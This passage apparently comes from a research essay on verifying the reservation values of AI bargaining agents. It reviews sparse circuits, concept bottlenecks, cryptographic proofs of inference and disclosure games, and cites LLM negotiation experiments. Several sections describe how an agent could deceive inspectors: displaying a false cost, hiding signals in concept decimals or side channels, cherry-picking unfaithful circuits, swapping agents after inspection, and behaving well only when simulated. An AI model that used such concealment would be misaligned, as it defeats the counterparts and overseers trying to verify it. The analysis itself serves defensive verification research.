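| Explicit objective | In the utility function or the setting for the reservation value | That the planner uses this figure, that the owner entered the true cost, and that the agent's beliefs are genuine |

Most of these agents could work without representing the cost of 40. If a sparse network learns from examples in which the right answer is to accept 70 or more, nothing in training rewards it for representing the cost. The limit on nonzero weights would, if anything, make it less likely to store a number it didn't use. Similarly, a program can contain the line `minimum = 70` without containing the cost.

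A concept bottleneck might have a slot for the cost and a rule that accepts any price at least 30 above it. But if the cost was 40 in every training example, the network could do just as well by ignoring the slot and using a fixed threshold of 70. The designer would have to train it on many different costs to get the network to use the slot.

Only the agent with an explicit objective has to contain a cost, because it can't calculate a profit without one. Since it also uses that cost to set its price, some lies would reduce the owner's profit. If the owner entered a cost of 70, the agent would set a price of 85, halfway between 70 and 100. The owner's true expected profit would fall from 9 to 6.75, since it would make 45 with probability 0.15. However, the owner could enter a cost of 60 and a belief that no buyer would pay more than 80. The agent would then set the same price as before, 70,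 and the owner would lose no profit by lying. A buyer that reads the objective therefore has to check the agent's beliefs as well.

In every design, the reservation value ultimately comes from the owner. An inspector can establish that the agent acts on a cost of 40, but needs outside evidence, such as invoices, to establish that this is the owner's true cost.

### When the agent works out the number afresh

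The seller's cost was a fixed number, but the payoff from walking away often depends on what the agent expects to happen next, and the agent may not work this out until it has to respond to an offer. For example, an owner might tell a language model to get a good price and give it access to the company's email. The model might not decide the least it should accept until it reads that another customer has cancelled. An inspector who had examined every one of the model's weights the day before would have found no reservation value, because none existed yet.

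The inspector can look in such an agent for the procedure that produces the number. Questioning a copy of the agent helps only if the copy has the same information as the agent in the talks, and its answer may be out of date after the next email. Verification would take some work even if the agent had an explicit utility function. Clifton asks how hard it would be for such an agent to prove how much it values conflict relative to peace, and the answer depends on what the agent thinks a conflict would lead to.

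Suppose the seller's threshold depends on ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether another buyer has called. These have 1,024 possible combinations. At seven questions per combination, a buyer that could only question a copy might need 7,168 questions, and with twenty circumstances it might need more than seven million. If each circumstance raised or lowered the threshold by a fixed amount, the buyer could test the copy once with none of the circumstances and once with each on its own, using only 77 questions. But the buyer couldn't establish that the amounts simply add up without testing the combinations, whereas someone reading the formula could see immediately whether they do. This is one of the better arguments for readable designs, but it applies only when the formula is simple. If a network calculates the threshold from everything in the email archive, reading the procedure may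 be no easier than running it.

### Goals and plans in small agents

Researchers have found something like goals and plans in a few small networks that nobody designed to be readable. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else after training, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

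At one layer partway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected the network's moves, the team replaced their activity with activity from a different maze and checked the network's preferred move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. That move changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The team could often steer the network towards a chosen location by changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have had other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the team hadn't found.

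The closest thing to a reservation value here is the distance at which the network stops going to the cheese. Mini and colleagues used a formula based on three distances to predict whether the network would go to the cheese. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". But they obtained the formula by recording the network's behavior in about 5,000 mazes. The channels showed where the cheese was, but nobody read from them how far the network would go to reach it.

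In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from the agent's internal activity where it would later move and which way it would push the boxes. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. The team then added the patterns the probes had learned to the agent's activity, to make it follow a longer route than it normally would. In the last layer, this redirected the agent's movement in 98.8% of attempts and the path of a box in 80.6%. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%.

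*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a similar network. Certain channels store the direction in which the network will push a box from each square. Learned connections extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At obstacles, negative values travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, which allows another route to form.

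This is good evidence that training can produce plans that people can find and alter. It is weaker evidence about goals, because in Sokoban every box belongs on a target and the agent never has to decide what a target is worth. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

Arghal and colleagues tried something similar on a language model with about 20 billion parameters, which moved through a grid described in text. Their probes recovered a rough map from the model's internal activity, including the approximate position of the goal. But the researchers had stated the goal in the prompt, so they knew what to look for, and finding it shows that the model understood the task. The model's behaviour also illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs,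 and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. Either a slight desire for keys or imperfect planning could explain this. Arghal and colleagues treat the key as a distraction, which is the more natural reading, but the moves alone don't establish it.

### A test with known reservation values

Researchers could largely settle the dispute by training agents whose reservation values they already know and asking an inspector to recover them. Three projects from 2026 have part of this set-up. *TERMS-Bench* has a language model buy from a simulated seller and infer the seller's hidden reservation price and other traits from its offers and wording. *PrefBench* has language models sell to simulated buyers whose willingness to pay and walk-away thresholds are hidden. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave a judge the true reservation prices and the transcript so that it could rate each agent's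 honesty. In each case the experimenters know the right answer, but whoever has to find it sees only the negotiation and can't inspect the agent's internals.

A fuller test would train many agents of each design, with costs spread evenly from 1 to 100 and thresholds that exceed those costs by varying markups, say from 0 to 40. If the markup were the same for every agent, an inspector could find the threshold with a few questions and work out the cost. With varying markups, an inspector who knew their range but could only question a copy of the agent would subtract the average of 20 and be wrong by about 10 on average. Always guessing 50 would give an average error of 25. A design would make reservation values readable only if an inspector who could see inside the agent had an average error clearly below 10.

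Agents of different designs would have to negotiate about equally well, or the comparison would favor designs that are readable only because they do little. Some agents should use their beliefs about other buyers to calculate what they would get without a deal, and the inspector should have to predict their reservation values in situations that never arose in training. An agent with an explicit objective and an honest owner would easily pass the basic version of the test, since its cost is written down. The result for sparse networks is much harder to guess, because nobody has yet trained one to bargain. The researchers should also train some agents of every design to display a false cost, and score the inspector separately on those.

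## Does the part that is read govern what the agent does?

An agent can display a false cost only if its readable part can differ from what determines its behaviour. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the behaviour. Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from developers inspecting their own models, who wanted a true reading because a false one would have hidden the faults they were looking for. The owner of a bargaining agent may want a false reading, as the owner of an averse responder does in the prize example.

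This makes evidence that a readable part is unfaithful more informative than evidence that it is faithful. If the part did not match the agent's behaviour even though nobody intended the mismatch, a counterpart should expect worse from an owner who wants one. The counterpart learns little from a developer's tests in which the part stayed faithful if the owner of the agent it faces could have trained that agent to pass them.

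### Circuits that the model was not using

Gao and colleagues showed that their sparse circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the tasks. But a circuit can be both even if its nodes behave differently in the full model than in the extracted circuit. Drori looked for such differences while replicating the work with small sparse models trained on simple stories. The main results held up, since the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one and the circuits looked easy to interpret. But further tests suggested that some of the circuits did not match what the models compute.

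Pruning switches off nodes until only a circuit remains. Because it can choose which nodes to switch off, it can apparently assemble a behaviour that the model never had. In one test, Drori used a nonsense version of a task in which the model reads a name and an action and has to continue with "he" or "she". Drori changed the right answers to "is" for a man's name and "when" for a woman's, a rule that a model trained on stories has no reason to learn. Pruning still found about 30 nodes that gave the "right" answer more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed about 10. Earlier researchers had seen something similar in vision networks with random weights.

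Some nodes also played different roles in the original and pruned models. One node took a negative value at women's names in the pruned model, but a positive value at men's names in the original. Another detected questions in the pruned model, but its activity in the original didn't distinguish them from statements. An attention head attended strongly back to the name in the original, but equally to every word in the pruned model.

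The most worrying result for a counterpart came from sentences about two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences that paired a man with a woman. A circuit can get all of these right by following the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender. In those sentences, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the second rule, and gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

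A counterpart that received one of those circuits would predict the agent's behavior correctly in every case like the ones used for pruning, but wrongly in some others. An owner could also run the procedure 100 times and hand over the circuit that makes the agent look best, without changing the agent.

Drori limits the conclusion to the pruning method and says the results reveal little about whether sparse training is promising. Drori also silenced nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average activity. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful ones, though they would have needed about 100 nodes just to choose between "he" and "she". The failures may therefore be rarer in Gao and colleagues' circuits, one of which correctly predicted mistakes that the complete model made on long lists.

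Part of the trouble came from a step that rescales the model's total activity. Pruning shrinks that activity, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left and makes a few nodes that contribute slightly to the right answer look decisive. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, circuits with the same loss were much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another.

What a unit does can depend heavily on the units around it, even in a well-studied circuit. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest weights. All 26 attention heads in a known circuit for picking the right name were still there, but the heads that normally promote that name now counted against it, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time. Checking only that the circuit was present would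 not have revealed this reversal.

A commenter on the replication, who had met the same problem in related work, proposed removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit as a better test. Suppose two of these nodes add 4 and −4 to a decision. A tester who always removes both will see no change and conclude that neither matters. A tester who removes random subsets will sometimes remove only one and see the decision change. Having an adversary search for the most damaging subset is stricter still, but the search needs limits, or it can break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. In a negotiation, the counterpart is the natural adversary and should choose the subsets.

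### A message in the decimal places

Concept bottlenecks have a similar problem when extra information leaks into a concept's value. The three-concept bargaining agent shows how this can happen. Its encoder should report only whether payment would be late, but suppose it produces these values:

| Payment | How the other side seems | "Payment would be late" | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Desperate | 0.94 | 1 |
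| Late | Confident | 0.90 | 1 |
| Prompt | Desperate | 0.10 | 0 |
| Prompt | Confident | 0.06 | 0 |

A reader who sees 0.94 or 0.90 correctly concludes that payment would be late. The difference of 0.04 also encodes whether the other side seems desperate, which the predictor can use. With a weight of −1 on this concept, the difference hardly affects the score, but a larger agent could spread the signal across many concepts. If the encoder shifted 200 concepts by 0.01 each in the direction that lowers the score, and their weights averaged 0.5 in absolute size, the score would fall by 1. That is the same effect as late payment, yet no single value or weight would look odd.

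Leakage can occur even when the designer is honest. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to report, as two numbers, whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They then trained a second network to decide from those numbers whether the digit was odd or even. Their images contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer to both questions was always "no" and the second network should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time. The first network's confidence depended on how far an image lay from the boundary of each concept, and this distance carried information about the rest of the image. The first network had not been trained to tell odd digits from even ones, so keeping the task out of its training does not prevent leakage.

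An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the right answer depended on three independent facts, but the bottleneck had slots for only two. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a network given the true values of those two facts scored 0.875. The bottleneck model scored 0.999, because the two slots also carried the third fact. The team then added an unlabelled slot for the third fact, but this slot did not reliably capture it and sometimes carried information about the other two.

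Training a model for accuracy can make its concepts lose all their meaning. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez compared ways of training a model to identify 200 bird species from 112 yes-or-no concepts. A soft bottleneck passes on the encoder's decimals, while a hard one passes on only 0s and 1s. As before, λ sets how much the concept labels count in training.

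| Type of bottleneck | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept predicted in light of earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the model identified most of the birds but almost never described one correctly. Correcting the concepts by hand often made such models' predictions worse, because it erased the information hidden in the concepts. A counterpart can treat worse predictions after a correction as a warning sign.

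### Closing the gap

Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 removes the information carried in the decimals, and the table suggests that this can be done without losing much accuracy. Predicting the concepts in sequence recovered most of the difference in accuracy, but training took about five times as long as for a soft model. These results assume that the list of concepts is complete, which is seldom true outside a carefully prepared dataset.

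Hard concepts can leak too. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about an image. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also identifies irrelevant concepts as a route for leakage. An encoder could set "the contract mentions shipping by sea" to 1 whenever the counterpart seemed desperate. That report would be false if the contract didn't mention it, and the counterpart could check by reading the contract. The counterpart would find it much harder to dispute a score of 0.94 that should have been 0.90.

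To handle incomplete lists of concepts, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of yes-or-no units to the hard bottleneck. This restored the lost accuracy, and corrections to the named concepts still worked. Their model can also make predictions without the side channel, by estimating its probable contents from the named concepts. A counterpart could ask to see the agent's decisions with and without the side channel.

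*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) turns that comparison into a score, the share of cases in which the prediction stays the same without the side channel. A modest number of cases is enough to measure it. With 10,000 independent cases, the chance that the measured share is off by 0.02 or more is below 0.1%. However, this guarantee covers only cases of the kind tested. An agent could also score 0.99 by using its side channel in 1% of cases, and those could be the cases where somebody threatens it.

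Other measures estimate how much more the learned concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts would. A low score can mean that the model doesn't rely on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage of 0.05 for a standard bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, averaged over concepts. ECBM's score is lower because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found in tests mostly on synthetic data that the estimates can also depend on the tool used.

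Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that useful models with incomplete concepts need some leakage, and that a training penalty can make it harmless. The penalty counts the errors the model still makes when someone sets every named concept to its true value, so the model learns to respond properly to the concepts. He tested this on a bird identification task with only 22 named concepts. A model that also had 500 unnamed units identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage, and it detected the named concepts about as well. On average, 4.3 of the leaky model's five heaviest weights for each species were also in the other model's top five, compared with 2.0 when it was trained without the penalty.

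This is a strong defence for a doctor or an engineer, who would rather have a partial explanation of an accurate model than a complete explanation of a poor one. It is weaker for a counterpart, because the agent's owner controls what the unnamed units learn. In the same study, an ordinary network trained with the penalty responded to edits of 22 chosen neurons, even though nobody had trained those neurons to match concepts. An owner could likewise train an agent to respond sensibly when an inspector changes a concept, while the unnamed units determine what it does in the cases that matter.

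### How small a residual would be safe?

A side channel of n yes-or-no units can distinguish 2<sup>n</sup> messages. One unit is enough to separate a resolute responder from an averse one, and seven can encode any whole-number price from 1 to 100. Havasi and colleagues used 20 units for a task with hospital records and 100 for the bird task. Twenty units could encode a different minimum price for each of two situations, with six left over.

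In a deceptive agent, the opaque network before the bottleneck could compare the offer with the true minimum price and send one unit meaning "refuse" through the side channel, instead of the price itself. Limiting the size of a side channel therefore gives a counterpart little protection unless the limit is zero.

A residual's share of a decision is also a poor guide to how much the residual matters. Steerling-8B's residual accounts for about an eighth of a typical logit. Suppose the concepts add 3.6 to the logit for "accept" and 3.4 to the logit for "refuse", and the residual adds 0.5 to the logit for "refuse". The residual supplies only about an eighth of the final 3.9, but it changes the decision from "accept" to "refuse".

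Sparsity can also mislead. An owner who found sparse training too expensive might take an opaque agent, delete most of its weights and present the result as readable. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this kind of pruning on a vision model. At 70% and 90% sparsity, the circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than before, roughly what deleting weights evenly would produce, and they took up no smaller a share of the remaining weights. A counterpart that only counted connections would wrongly treat the smaller circuits as evidence that the agent was readable.

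Theoretical work shows that a model's owner can plant some behaviours in it that no inspection could find, even with full access to the model. Designs with less opaque computation leave the owner fewer places to hide them. A short program leaves almost none, unless it calls a language model.

### Is the agent inspected the agent that acts?

A counterpart could ask the owner to remove the side channel and round the concepts before the talks, but it would then have to know that the owner had not put the side channel back or sent a different agent. The same problem came up in the discussion of Clifton's essay on conflict between AGIs, which suggests that an AGI could let others inspect a copy of it. A reader asked how anyone would verify that the copy was genuine. A co-author agreed that ignoring this problem can lead people to overstate the case for optimism, and knew of no work on program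 games that explains how an agent would get enough evidence that it holds the other's actual code. The co-authors had assumed that AGIs might find solutions people can't foresee, though AGIs might also find new ways to deceive.

Other commenters suggested giving the counterpart access to the machine the agent is communicating from. But that agent could still be a modified version of a more capable one elsewhere, perhaps an offline copy waiting for a trigger. A simulated copy of the agent might also notice the simulation and behave differently, which is a reason to read an agent as well as run it.

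The simplest technical aid is a hash, a short string computed from a file so that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same string. The owner signs the hash of the agent's weights and code, and an inspector checks that the file it reads has that hash. This stops the owner from later claiming that the inspector read a different file, but the owner can still run a different one.

Attested hardware addresses that gap. A protected chip measures the software it loads and signs the result with a key that the owner should be unable to extract. The counterpart then has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's physical protection. That protection is a weak point, because the owner usually has physical access to the machine and researchers have extracted keys from protected processors.

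A trusted third party could instead run the agent on its own server and record any changes, as one commenter on Clifton's essay proposed. This would work well for companies that already share a trading platform or a regulator. It is less promising for rival states, which may have no third party they both trust with their agents.

### What a cryptographic proof costs

A proof of inference requires less trust. The owner publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a hash, and sends with each output a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. If the method is zero-knowledge, the proof reveals nothing else about the weights. Someone still has to read the weights, but an auditor acceptable to both sides could do so once and sign the hash. The proofs would then show that every later offer came from the weights the auditor read.

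This is slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares zkLLM, a zero-knowledge method measured on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B, with a lighter protocol.

| Method | Time to produce the proof | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 388.3 seconds | 183 kB | 2.36 seconds |
| Lighter protocol | A few milliseconds | About 3.4 MB | 0.012 seconds |

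If every offer needed its own zkLLM proof, generating the proofs for ten offers would take more than an hour. The lighter protocol is fast because the owner commits to all the intermediate results but reveals only those along a path through the network. This is a spot check, so it is most useful when the counterpart can repeat it or punish an owner it catches cheating. The owner also has to reveal the weights along that path.

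Proofs for larger models appear feasible for the counterpart to check. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) reports that its framework can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, while keeping the proof's size and checking time constant. The owner still has to produce the proof, which takes more work as the amount of computation grows. *NanoZK* (2026) shortens the proving time by proving each layer separately. With enough machines working in parallel, the proof takes about as long as running the model once and proving its slowest layer.

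Proofs should be much faster for small agents, but making an agent readable doesn't by itself make them faster. Steerling-8B is larger than Llama-2-7B and would probably take at least as long. A weight-sparse network with 10 million nonzero weights would take about half a second if the time per nonzero weight were the same as zkLLM's time per weight and the zeros took no time. But if only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the network's matrices have 10 billion entries, more than Llama-2-7B has parameters, so a proof system that processed every entry would save no time.

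The counterpart may not need cryptography to check a decision made by a small decision tree or the two-line bargaining program. If it has the code and knows the inputs, it can rerun the decision and compare the result. Small readable agents lose this practical advantage if the program calls a large language model, because someone then has to rerun that model or prove its output.

Similar methods could cover training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed to prove training for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters by adding up measurements of individual operations. The owner commits to the released weights once and can reuse that commitment in later audits. In principle, such a proof could show that an owner trained a concept layer with the promised labels and penalty, but not that a label giving the seller's cost as 40 was true.

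Even a perfect proof of inference leaves two gaps in a negotiation, one of which is that the input may be hidden. In NanoZK's protocol, the owner keeps the input secret and publishes only a hash of its encoded form. If a language model's reservation price is in its instructions, the owner could run the right weights with a price that no inspector has read. The owner would therefore have to disclose or commit to the instructions as well.

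The other gap opens if the talks fail, because a counterpart can reject an offer that comes without a proof but can't reject an attack for that reason. The owner could use the inspected agent to negotiate and another to fight, or overrule the inspected agent and not fight at all. To rule this out, the owner would have to give the inspected agent sole control of the means of fighting, and the counterpart would have to verify that too.

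## Does an agent gain by being readable?

Even if a counterpart could read an agent's true reservation value and be certain it would face that same agent, the agent's owner would still have to allow the reading. In the prize example, the owner has little reason to do so. When resolute and averse responders are equally common, reading saves 0.1 per encounter by preventing fights, and the proposer gets all of it.

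Other mixes of responders are worse for the owner. If 80% are resolute, a proposer that can't read them offers everyone 0.4, because offering 0.1 would earn it only 0.5 on average. No fights occur, so reading only lowers the averse responder's share.

| With 80% resolute responders | Proposer can't read the type | Proposer reads the type |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute responder gets | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Averse responder gets | 0.4 | 0.1 |
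| Proposer gets on average | 0.60 | 0.66 |

These results depend on the proposer making the only offer. If the responder made the offer instead, either type would ask for 0.6, because the proposer expects 0.4 from a fight. The responder would then lose nothing by being readable.

### When silence counts as bad news

An owner that refuses to let others read its agent may reveal information by refusing. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that when people can prove what they know, others treat silence as bad news, so nearly everyone ends up disclosing. Economists call this unraveling.

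*Verifiable Disclosure with Strategic Withholding* (Jiang, 2023) presents Grossman's example of a manager who wants to sell a firm for as much as possible. The firm's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The manager can prove the value or stay silent, but can't lie. Buyers might at first pay 0.5, the average value, for a firm whose manager stays silent. Managers whose firms are worth more than 0.5 therefore prove it. The remaining firms are worth between 0 and 0.5, so buyers lower their price to 0.25. Managers whose firms are worth more than 0.25 then prove it too, and the price falls to 0.125. This continues until buyers pay nothing for a firm whose manager stays silent.

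Clifton describes the same process for agents that might fight. The most resolute agents prove their resolve, because weaker opponents then give in. Opponents conclude that a silent agent is not among the most resolute, so the next most resolute agents have nothing to gain from silence either.

An agent can be worse off when it has no way to hide the truth. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it doesn't know which it faces. If everyone knows the agent can lie, the attacker ignores its claims and always raids. If everyone knows it can't lie, it announces a strong castle whenever it has one, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Suppose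 destruction costs the agent 10 and a raid costs it 3. The agent then loses an average of 5 if it can't lie, compared with 3 if it can.

Similar pressure could affect which design people choose. Miller and colleagues say an agent that declines to make itself visibly honest is like a person who could cast a truth spell on themselves before a business negotiation but doesn't. If readable agents were common and cheap, a counterpart might suspect that anyone using an opaque agent had something to hide.

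According to the lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025), however, unraveling requires that disclosure be free and that the market know the manager has private information. In Grossman's example, if proving a firm's value costs 0.1, managers whose firms are worth less than 0.2 stay silent, and buyers pay 0.1 for a silent firm. If proof is free but half of all managers have no evidence, a manager who has evidence stays silent when the firm is worth less than about 0.41, because buyers can't tell this manager from those without evidence.

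Neither condition holds for AI agents at present. Readable designs need more computing power or perform worse than opaque ones. Most agents are opaque because developers built them to perform well, so an averse agent does not stand out by being opaque.

In the prize example, unraveling can stall even if proving its type doesn't lower a responder's payoff. A resolute responder gets 0.4 whether it fights in silence or proves its type, so even the slightest loss from disclosing would stop it from doing so. The proposer could give it a reason to disclose by promising 0.41 to any responder that proved it was resolute. If 80% of responders are resolute, this promise would raise the proposer's average payoff from 0.6 to about 0.65, because the proposer could then offer every silent responder 0.1. Each resolute responder would gain 0.01 by disclosing, and each averse one would lose 0.3.

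*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies further situations in which a party can gain by staying silent. Under certain conditions, a party that chooses what to prove can do as well in equilibrium as one that can commit beforehand to any rule for revealing information.

### Proving strength without exposing a weakness

Sometimes an agent wants to prove its strength but can't do so safely. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and country 2 accepts or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. It also doesn't know which of two places is country 2's weak point. Country 1 would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it won't attack if the two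 are equally likely. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find the weak point.

If country 1 thinks a strong opponent is sufficiently unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Being able to disclose everything doesn't prevent this. Suppose the resolute responder in the prize example had a weak point, and an attack on that point would reduce its payoff by 0.15. If the responder admitted inspectors and received an offer of 0.4, the attack would leave it with 0.25, whereas it gets 0.4 by refusing inspection and fighting.

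DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its private information only to a counterpart that meets stated conditions. Each player submits a device that can examine the other players' devices before acting. The device then chooses an action and decides, for each other player, whether to reveal its owner's private information. If country 1's device is committed to a fair division and no sneak attack, country 2's device reveals all of country 2's private information and carries out its side of the deal. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes country 1.

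They prove a folk theorem for these games, which is a result about all the outcomes that rational players can sustain. An outcome has to meet two conditions. It must be feasible, meaning that some rule for choosing actions, given everyone's types, would produce it. It must also be interim individually rational. For every player j and every type t<sub>j</sub> that the player might be:

x<sub>j</sub>(t<sub>j</sub>) ≥ max over a<sub>j</sub> of E[u<sub>j</sub>(t, a<sub>j</sub>, τ<sub>−j</sub>)]

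The left side is player j's payoff from the deal. On the right, u<sub>j</sub> is j's payoff when the players' types are t, a<sub>j</sub> is any action j might take instead of keeping to the deal, and τ<sub>−j</sub> is the other players' punishment. E averages over the others' types, which j doesn't know. The condition requires that each type gets at least as much from the deal as it could secure while the others punished it and kept their own information hidden. The punishment can't depend on j's type, because j may not have revealed it.

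In the prize example, the punishment is a fight, so a resolute responder must get at least 0.4, an averse one at least 0.1, and the proposer at least 0.4 on average. Suppose the types are equally likely and the parties agree on 0.45 for a resolute responder and 0.15 for an averse one. The proposer then averages 0.70 instead of 0.65, and both types of responder gain 0.05. With conditional disclosure, an agent can gain by being readable. However, the old division of 0.4 and 0.1 also meets the conditions, and the theorem doesn't determine which deal the parties will reach. DiGiovanni and Clifton recognise that agents could still fail to coordinate on one.

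Without verified disclosure, the deal would also have to be incentive compatible, meaning that no type would gain by pretending to be another. The deal of 0.45 and 0.15 fails this requirement, since an averse responder would gain 0.3 by claiming to be resolute. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem with the requirement in 2013. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop it because they assume that a player can disclose its true type or nothing, but never a false type. The assumption also lets their agents reach efficient bargains that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out for parties whose valuations stay private. It is a demanding assumption because it requires the counterpart to be able to verify what it reads.

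The devices in the proof cooperate only if the other devices exactly match the expected ones, so a harmless difference in wording would lead to punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that simulates its counterpart, as Oesterheld's program does in the prisoner's dilemma. It discloses and cooperates if the simulated counterpart does so too. Like Oesterheld's, it does both unconditionally with a small probability ε. A simulated program cannot detect how deep in the chain of simulations it is running. If it could detect that it was being simulated, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

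The unconditional steps leave the program slightly exploitable. A player that deviates can gain at most:

largest possible payoff × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

With a prize of 1 and ε at 0.01, this is about 0.02.

### A readable part and a private part

Conditional disclosure requires a design with a part that a counterpart can read without seeing the rest. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a counterpart with an agent's source code might read the private information in it and disclose nothing in return. They suggest modular architectures, in which an owner could expose the code for an agent's strategy but not the code that holds its private information.

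They also propose a secure box where copies of the agents inspect each other's full code. The copies report only what their devices have agreed to disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for people. With a hypothetical pill, generals could inspect each other's weapons and negotiate, but couldn't use what they had learned in a later attack. The idea is more practical for software, because its owners can delete a copy.

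The four readable designs differ in how easily an owner could show one part alone.

| Design | What the owner could show | What might still expose or undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse network | The circuit that compares an offer with the minimum | Its connections to the rest of the network |
| Concept bottleneck | The predictor and selected concepts | Leakage, side channels and the hidden concepts |
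| Program | The module that sets the minimum | Any other code or language model that the module calls |
| Explicit objective | The utility function and reservation value | The private beliefs used to calculate the reservation value |

Sparse networks are the least suited to partial disclosure, because training doesn't separate what the owner wants to show from what it wants to hide. To check a circuit's other connections, a counterpart would also have to follow them into parts the owner may want to keep private. The gradient routing method of Cloud and colleagues might help by confining knowledge of a weak point to one region of a network. The owner could delete that region from the copy it lends out, but the counterpart would then be inspecting a slightly different agent.

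A concept bottleneck lets the owner choose which named concepts to show. The owner could reveal how heavily the agent weighs late payment and hide the concept for its own cash reserves. But the counterpart couldn't rule out that the hidden concept determined the decision, and information about the reserves might leak through a visible concept anyway.

Programs and explicit objectives are better suited because a designer can choose which parts to reveal. The supplier's agent described earlier could show its utility function and reservation value of 0.5 without showing how it predicts the counterpart's offers. But if the 0.5 depends on a confidential offer from another buyer, the counterpart can't check the figure without seeing that offer or trusting someone who has.

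Selective disclosure makes verification harder in general, because a search for side channels needs access to what the owner wants to hide. The secure box would solve this if the copies could understand each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained neural networks could do so unless their developers coordinated. Miller and colleagues suggest that a group of AI systems could submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. Everyone would have to trust that program, and it would have to find a utility function in the code.

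### Giving language models the other side's price

Two experiments from 2026 tested what language models do when they know the other side's reservation price. The researchers supplied the prices in the prompts, and no agent read anything from another agent's internals. The results are therefore evidence about who benefits when an agent is read successfully, but not about whether such reading is possible.

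Miceli-Barone and colleagues had each of five models bargain with a copy of itself over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds. In each round, the buyer and seller named prices and sent messages at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they made a deal at the midpoint between the two. An agent that didn't know the other side's price limit knew the range it came from. The researchers ran 80 negotiations for each model in each condition.

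The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus, which is the gap between the two reservation prices. Failed negotiations count as zero.

| Model | Neither knows the other's limit | Only the seller knows the other's limit | Only the buyer knows the other's limit | Both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
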